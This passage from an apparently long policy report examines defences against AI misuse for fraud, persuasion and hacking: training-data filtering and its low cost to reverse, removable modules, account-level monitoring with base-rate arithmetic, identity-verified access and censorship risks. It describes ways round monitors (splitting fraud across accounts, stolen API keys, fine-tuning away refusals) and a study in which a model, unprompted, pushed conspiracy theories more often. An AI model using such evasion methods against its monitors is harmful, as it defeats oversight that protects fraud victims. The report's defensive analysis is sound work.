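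Rathi and Radford also found that even small rates of labelling error made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold could compensate, but it would somewhat weaken other abilities. They caution that their classifier finds text *about* a subject, which is only a proxy for text that teaches the capability, and that some passages may build the capability without mentioning the subject. This caution applies directly to persuasion and hacking.

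### What it costs to put the knowledge back

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of recovery in dollars. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as other language models learn from sequences of words. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

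The filtered models lost ability mainly on viral proteins. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, they improved from the smallest model to the largest by 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered models did on viral proteins, and by 99 per cent as much on other proteins. However, one viral family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78 per cent of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting viral sequences, and its predictions about mutations hardly changed for some other families.

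Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100.

These prices cover only computing and assume that the attacker already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get, since producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Knowledge of viral proteins was cheap to restore partly because the sequences are in public databases. So filtering an open-weight model's training data protects best when the removed material is hard to find elsewhere.

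By that standard, security and persuasion are poor candidates for exclusion. Suryanto and colleagues found plenty of security writing in open web collections. Dalmiere and colleagues needed only about ten passes over a published set of arguments to make their model more persuasive, and they describe the method as computationally accessible. The risk is lower for a company that keeps its model closed, because outsiders cannot freely retrain it.

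### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

Filtering for toxicity has been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that filtering did not consistently make the models harder to tamper with. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small number of documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

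Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in the November update to the *International AI Safety Report*. They say removing harmful knowledge may do more to prevent complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than simple ones, such as offensive text. They also warn that it is hard to confirm that none remains in a dataset of this size.

Skill in persuasion doesn't fit neatly into either of O'Brien's groups. Unlike rudeness, it takes competence, but that competence doesn't come from a small number of documents. A particular laboratory finding may appear in only a handful of papers, and a model that never reads them is unlikely to work it out from novels and news reports. The protein study supports this, because removing some viral families from the data mostly affected performance on those families, and the models did not make up the loss from the others. But a model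 can learn from almost any good writing how to acknowledge someone's worries, cite a source or appeal to fairness. To remove those lessons, a developer would have to discard advice columns, speeches, charity appeals and a good deal of fiction.

There is some evidence that persuasion carries over from harmless subjects to harmful ones. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on harmless examples of persuasion, then tested how often it tried to persuade people without being told to. Its attempts to argue for conspiracy theories rose from 23 to 59 per cent of cases. For plainly harmful claims, they rose only from 0 to 4 per cent, but the training examples had contained nothing harmful. The test counted attempts, so it measured the model's inclination to persuade more than its ability.

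Filtering would only partly work for fraud. A guide to organising a fake investment scheme contains specific knowledge that a filter could remove. But writing the messages that win a victim's trust requires no such guide. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted ordinary help with language, and a model that could not give that help would be of little use to anyone.

No published experiment appears to have removed persuasive or fraudulent text from pretraining data and then measured what the model could still do. The case against filtering in these areas therefore rests on reasoning about how models acquire skills. I find this reasoning convincing for persuasion and scam messages, but less so for planning complicated frauds.

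### What happens to cyber skill?

Hacking combines both kinds of ability. Knowledge of a particular flaw or an unusual technique may come from a few documents, but finding a new flaw mostly requires reading code carefully. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of a possible downside of filtering, because a developer who limits coding ability to prevent attacks also makes the model less valuable to customers.

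One experiment did filter security text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained 800-million-parameter models on web pages, code and scientific papers, and added or left out about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: cybersecurity (in the form of research papers), virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

On average, the filtered models were worse at predicting text on the subjects left out, but almost as good at everything else. In a second experiment, the researchers kept virology and left out the other three subjects. The drop in performance on those three grew with model size, up to 5 billion parameters.

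This is evidence that a filter can remove some knowledge of what security researchers write, but it is weak evidence about the ability to hack. The test measured how well a model predicted text, averaged over several subjects, not whether it could find or exploit a flaw. All the models had also learned from a large collection of ordinary code.

Anthropic's recent models are better evidence of how much cyber skill comes from general ability. ITPro reports that the company experimented with selectively reducing cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not disclose the method. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model's cyber ability to be similar to its predecessor's.

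Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cyber tasks. The company's *System Card* (2026) says that any cyber skill the model has probably comes from its general improvement. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4 per cent of cases on one of Anthropic's tests, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5, the company's strongest cyber model at the time. But Opus 5 turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

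A second test, on the Firefox browser, shows the same gap, which is closing fast. In the system card figures that onyxdigital cites in *It was in the system card*, Opus 4.8 produced working exploits in 22 of 250 trials, Opus 5 in 131 and Mythos 5 in 221. Anthropic had avoided cyber training for both Opus models, so the sixfold rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 came without that training.

None of this tests filtering, because avoiding cyber tasks in training is different from removing security documents from pretraining data. But it suggests that a model can become good at finding flaws mainly by becoming good at programming. Exploiting them may take more specialised skill, since Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on many general tests but was much worse at exploitation. If so, developers can withhold some of what attackers want while leaving defenders able to find flaws, at least until models' general ability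 is enough for exploitation too. However, Anthropic's distillation experiments suggest that dangerous cyber abilities can spread even without much text on the subject.

### Confining a capability to a removable part

Leaving text out of the training data also denies it to people with a good reason to use it. Developers can instead let the model learn the material but store most of it in parameters that they can switch off.

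Roland and colleagues added a small module to the model for each of their four subjects. When the model trains on a security paper, the security module always changes, but the shared part of the model changes only about half the time. The developer can later switch the module off for the general public and leave it on for, say, a vetted security team. The results were close to those of filtering, and the method required one training run instead of five.

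The method also works better than filtering when labels are missing, which is useful if classifiers overlook expert text. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, the filtered model did as well on the restricted subjects as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through its training. The model restricted using modules did only as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through, so the modules withheld more. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

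The labels in that experiment were missing at random, but a real classifier is likely to miss the same kind of document repeatedly. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, using monitors with consistent blind spots and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Shilov and colleagues tested a related method on a much smaller model, which was trained on Wikipedia and stored its knowledge of biology in a reserved set of parameters. It needed about 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model needed 92 million tokens of further training to relearn the biology, the same as with strict filtering and about seven times as many as after unlearning.

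Giving a model removable parts doesn't make its skills any easier to separate. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. If a model finds flaws by reading code carefully, that skill will be in the shared part, and switching off the security module won't remove it. Moving the skill into the module would make the public version worse at finding mistakes in its own code.

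## What can be learned from conversations, accounts and outcomes?

When harm depends on how an answer is used, a company can sometimes tell honest users from harmful ones by looking at the whole conversation, the account's past activity, and what happened to the person who received the text. A label on a single answer can't make this distinction. The additional information is most useful for training safety filters and deciding which accounts to ban. It is less useful for training the model, which usually doesn't have most of it when writing an answer.

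If a thief and a bank employee use the same prompt *x* to request a courteous email and receive the same answer *y*, a score *s*(*x*, *y*) will be identical for both. Including the context *c* in the score, as *s*(*x*, *y*, *c*), makes it possible to distinguish them if their contexts differ. How useful this is depends largely on who has the context and whether they get it in time.

### The whole conversation

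OpenAI calls the stages of a typical scam the ping (first contact), the zing (a strong emotion such as love or fear) and the sting (the request for money). One investment scam often began with replies to social media posts about golf by American men in their 40s who worked in medicine. A remark about golf or an affectionate message is harmless by itself, but the sequence reveals the scam, because few honest friendships move from golf to affection to a deposit on an investment platform.

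A developer could train a safety filter to recognise such sequences by labelling complete conversations as fraudulent or honest. The developer could also train the model on these conversations by having a grader score each answer in light of the preceding conversation. The model might then help with affectionate messages but respond more cautiously when the user wants to mention an investment.

A conversation-level filter works only if the whole conversation reaches the model in a single chat, which often doesn't happen. In the fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram, where staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. Each victim experienced one continuous courtship, but if a scammer opens a new chat for every message, a conversation-level filter has no more text to check than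 a message-level one.

### The account over time

An account's history brings those separate chats together. Some users in the Indonesian operation revealed the scam in requests not meant for victims, for example by asking for tax advice and giving their occupation as "scammer". The operation also had ChatGPT write daily reports with a "kill" value for each target, the amount it hoped to take in the final payment. A filter that checked only the flirtatious messages would have missed both clues.

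OpenAI says it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", partly because so much misuse falls in the gray zone. Many accounts in the Korean-language group, for example, were active within narrow time windows. Investigators can also use evidence from elsewhere. At least one account in the Chinese-language group was registered to an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages.

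Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of investigation to be much easier than building safety into a model. In AI Snake Oil, they note that an analyst may have hundreds of queries from one account, can take time to study them, and can treat an attack that has already happened as evidence of intent. But they also said in 2024 that developers had disclosed too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, but that count leaves out any it missed.

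A developer can train a filter directly on account histories. To train the model to use them, the developer has to put each history, or a summary of it, into the prompt. OpenAI did a simple version of this when it trained GPT-6 Astra to be stricter with users the company had flagged. Any errors in the flagging then affect which users the model is stricter with.

### Why several flags are better than one

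An invented example shows why an account's history can help. Suppose a company handles a million conversations, of which 1,000, or 0.1 per cent, are fraudulent. Its detector flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent conversations and 1 per cent of the honest ones. That makes 900 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8 per cent of the flags are right. Honest conversations are so common that even a small error rate produces many more false alarms than correct flags.

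Now suppose that these conversations come from 100,000 accounts with ten conversations each, and that 100 of the accounts are responsible for all the fraud. The company investigates an account only if the detector flags at least three of its ten conversations. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that an honest account reaches three flags is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ − 45 × 0.01² × 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.00011.

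The three subtracted terms are the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags. About 11 of the 99,900 honest accounts reach three flags, as do nearly all the fraudulent ones, so about 90 per cent of the accounts the rule catches are fraudulent.

In reality the errors are not independent, because people tend to use a model for the same things repeatedly. A bank employee who writes sample scams for staff training, or a novelist whose hero is a con artist, will set off the detector many times. Suppose 0.5 per cent of honest accounts belong to such people and the detector flags half of their conversations. Suppose also that it flags everyone else's slightly less often than before, so that the overall false alarm rate stays at 1 per cent. About 477 honest accounts would then reach three flags.

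| Rule | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag single conversations | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Three flags per account, independent errors | 100 | 11 | 90% |
| Three flags per account, clustered errors | 100 | 477 | 17% |

Missed frauds also cluster in particular accounts. If 100 accounts each contain ten fraudulent conversations, a detector that finds 90 per cent of those conversations might find nine in every account, or it might find all ten in 90 accounts and none in the other 10. Those 10 accounts could well belong to the most skilful fraudsters, and waiting for more conversations would not expose them.

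Fraudsters can also spread their work across many accounts. If each of the 1,000 fraudulent conversations were in a separate account with nine ordinary conversations, the three-flag rule would find only about 3 of those accounts. The Korean-language group gave each account a single narrow task, which may have had a similar effect, whether or not the group intended it.

A customer's good record offers no protection when criminals steal access to the account, because the honest customer built up that record. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use the company's account with an AI provider, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

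### What happened to the people addressed

A report from someone who has lost money is the most direct evidence of fraud, and it doesn't share the detector's weaknesses. In the example with clustered errors, the odds that a flagged account is fraudulent are 100 to 477. Suppose a fraudulent account is 50 times as likely as an honest one to draw such a report. A report then raises the odds to 5,000 to 477, a probability of 91 per cent.

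AI companies seldom get reports from victims, who are unlikely to know which model wrote the messages. OpenAI's main evidence about losses in the Indonesian operation was what the scammers typed, which suggested that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this. Outside information is sometimes available. The FBI, for example, publicly warned about another operation, in which fake law firms offered to recover money that people had lost to scams.

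Outcomes can help train a safety filter by providing labels for old conversations. Once investigators have traced a fraud to an account, they can mark the conversations that contributed to it. Marking all of the account's conversations would train the filter to flag ordinary translation and office work, because scammers use models for those too.

Training the model itself on outcomes would be much harder. The harm may come months after the answer, and it depends on many things besides the text. OpenAI found that some AI-generated social media posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, most likely because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. A model trained on results like these would learn mostly from noise. The 2025 persuasion study did train a reward model on an outcome, but that outcome was a change of opinion that volunteers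 reported minutes later, and researchers could not run the same experiment with people's savings.

Outcomes are least informative about persuasion. A company may discover that its network was broken into, and a defrauded customer usually finds out eventually, but someone persuaded by propaganda has no loss to report and may be pleased to have changed their mind.

A refusal doesn't reveal the outcome either. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help.

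### Checking who the user is

A company can also ask users to prove who they are before it gives them riskier help. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and their level of access. OpenAI began its programme for security professionals in February 2026 and announced plans in April to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users who pass an identity check get fewer refusals on dual-use work, and those who provide further proof can apply for more permissive models.

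*OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (Tarre, 2026) describes two new tiers that the programme had by August. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models for more advanced tasks, including validating exploits. In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, at first only for a small number of approved customers because of concern about misuse, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

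Verification works by reducing the share of users who are attackers. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 100 of them attackers, and the checks stop 95 of the attackers but also turn away a fifth of the honest applicants. Attackers then make up about 1 in 16,000 approved users instead of 1 in 1,000. The expected harm per user falls as long as the permissive model is less than 16 times as useful to an attacker as the ordinary one. The 19,980 honest people turned away might include students and volunteers without an employer to vouch for them. OpenAI says it wants clear, objective criteria so that it doesn't decide arbitrarily who gets access.

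An identity check can't show what someone intends to do. The criminal who claimed to have collected rewards from companies for reporting flaws while extorting them might have looked like a genuine security researcher. Approved accounts are also worth stealing. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that individuals with access to the most permissive models have had to turn on stronger login protection since June 2026.

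OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set for a test. The scope gives the model some of the information about permission that the code lacks. But the scope comes from the user, so someone else still has to check that the network's owner agreed to it.

It is hard to see how verified access could work for fraud or persuasion. Security testing is a recognisable profession of limited size, but almost everyone has a good reason to write a polite email or argue for a cause.

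### Holding back models until filters improve

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" the company thinks more capable models require. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that this was mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment.

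The pause on releases makes sense if harm rises with competence. Suppose a filter misses 10 per cent of attacks, and a new model makes each attack twice as damaging. The filter then has to cut its misses to 5 per cent to keep the expected harm the same. Amodei's company trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and his statement is also an admission that refusals are not enough. However, the explanation gives no error rates and doesn't identify the kinds of misuse the classifiers were missing, so outsiders can't judge how far short the classifiers fell.

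### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model, because the user controls the context. Someone who wants to misuse a model can leave out whatever would reveal the purpose, and better training can't supply the missing information. They apply this argument to disinformation as well as phishing, and cite research in which true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

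Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers put in place. This is compatible with the view in this report, because those safeguards can include misuse classifiers and identity checks, which are separate from the model. The remaining disagreement is over how much protection should come from the developer and how much from email providers, banks and others who encounter the attack later.

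The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because monitoring needs an operator who can see what users do, and nobody monitors a model that a fraudster has downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This would cover companies that rent out access to open models, but a criminal gang that runs a model on its own computers would be responsible for reporting its own misuse. The people behind the campaign against the Japanese prime minister appear to have been able to run models themselves, because the user's reports described using locally deployed AI models, especially Chinese ones.

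The lack of an operator for open models strengthens the case for defending against persuasion and fraud with tools such as email scanners, which work whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defences place a heavy burden on the rest of society. One could instead conclude that safety must be built into an open model, since nothing else travels with it, and *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues more generally that some protections belong there. But fine-tuning can remove an open model's refusals, and filtering its training data would do little about ordinary skill in writing.

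### Privacy and censorship

A company that looks for patterns across conversations has to keep them, and sometimes people have to read them. In the example with clustered errors, investigators would open the histories of 477 honest accounts to find 100 fraudulent ones. The burden would fall repeatedly on the same kinds of people, such as novelists and fraud trainers. Scammers also paste in messages from victims, who never agreed to share them with an AI company.

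Some customers arrange for OpenAI not to keep their data, which also removes evidence an investigator would need. OpenAI warns that it may limit this arrangement for its more permissive cyber models, particularly when customers reach them through another company's platform. A security firm that handles confidential client data might therefore have to choose between keeping that data private and using the more permissive models.

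The censorship objection is that whoever controls a filter decides what counts as harm. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that better methods for preventing harmful output are also better methods for suppressing information, and that filters on a finished model are the easiest to abuse because changing them requires no retraining. They describe how the Chinese model Yi-large wrote an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then replaced it with a refusal. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

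Account histories would make such a system more dangerous, since a government could use them to find out who had been asking. People can also abuse public reporting. According to OpenAI, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement described tactics that included filing abusive reports against dissidents' social media accounts. A company that trained its filters on unchecked complaints could silence the people complained about.

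Ball and Hackemann discuss two replies. The first is that governments have other ways to censor, such as banning a model outright, and that courts in democracies limit what governments can do. This is true, but it does little to reassure people in countries without independent courts. The second goes further than Ball and Hackemann do and calls for an end to alignment research, partly because nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for harmful content. They reject this because models without safeguards would make crime and terrorism easier. Instead they want outside audits of what models suppress, and enough competition that users can switch. But competition would also let a fraudster banned by one company switch to another.

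The risk of censorship varies with the kind of misuse. Theft and computer break-ins have fairly settled legal definitions, and both leave a victim whose report someone can check. Harmful persuasion often has neither, so a company monitoring accounts for it would have to rely much more on its own political judgement.
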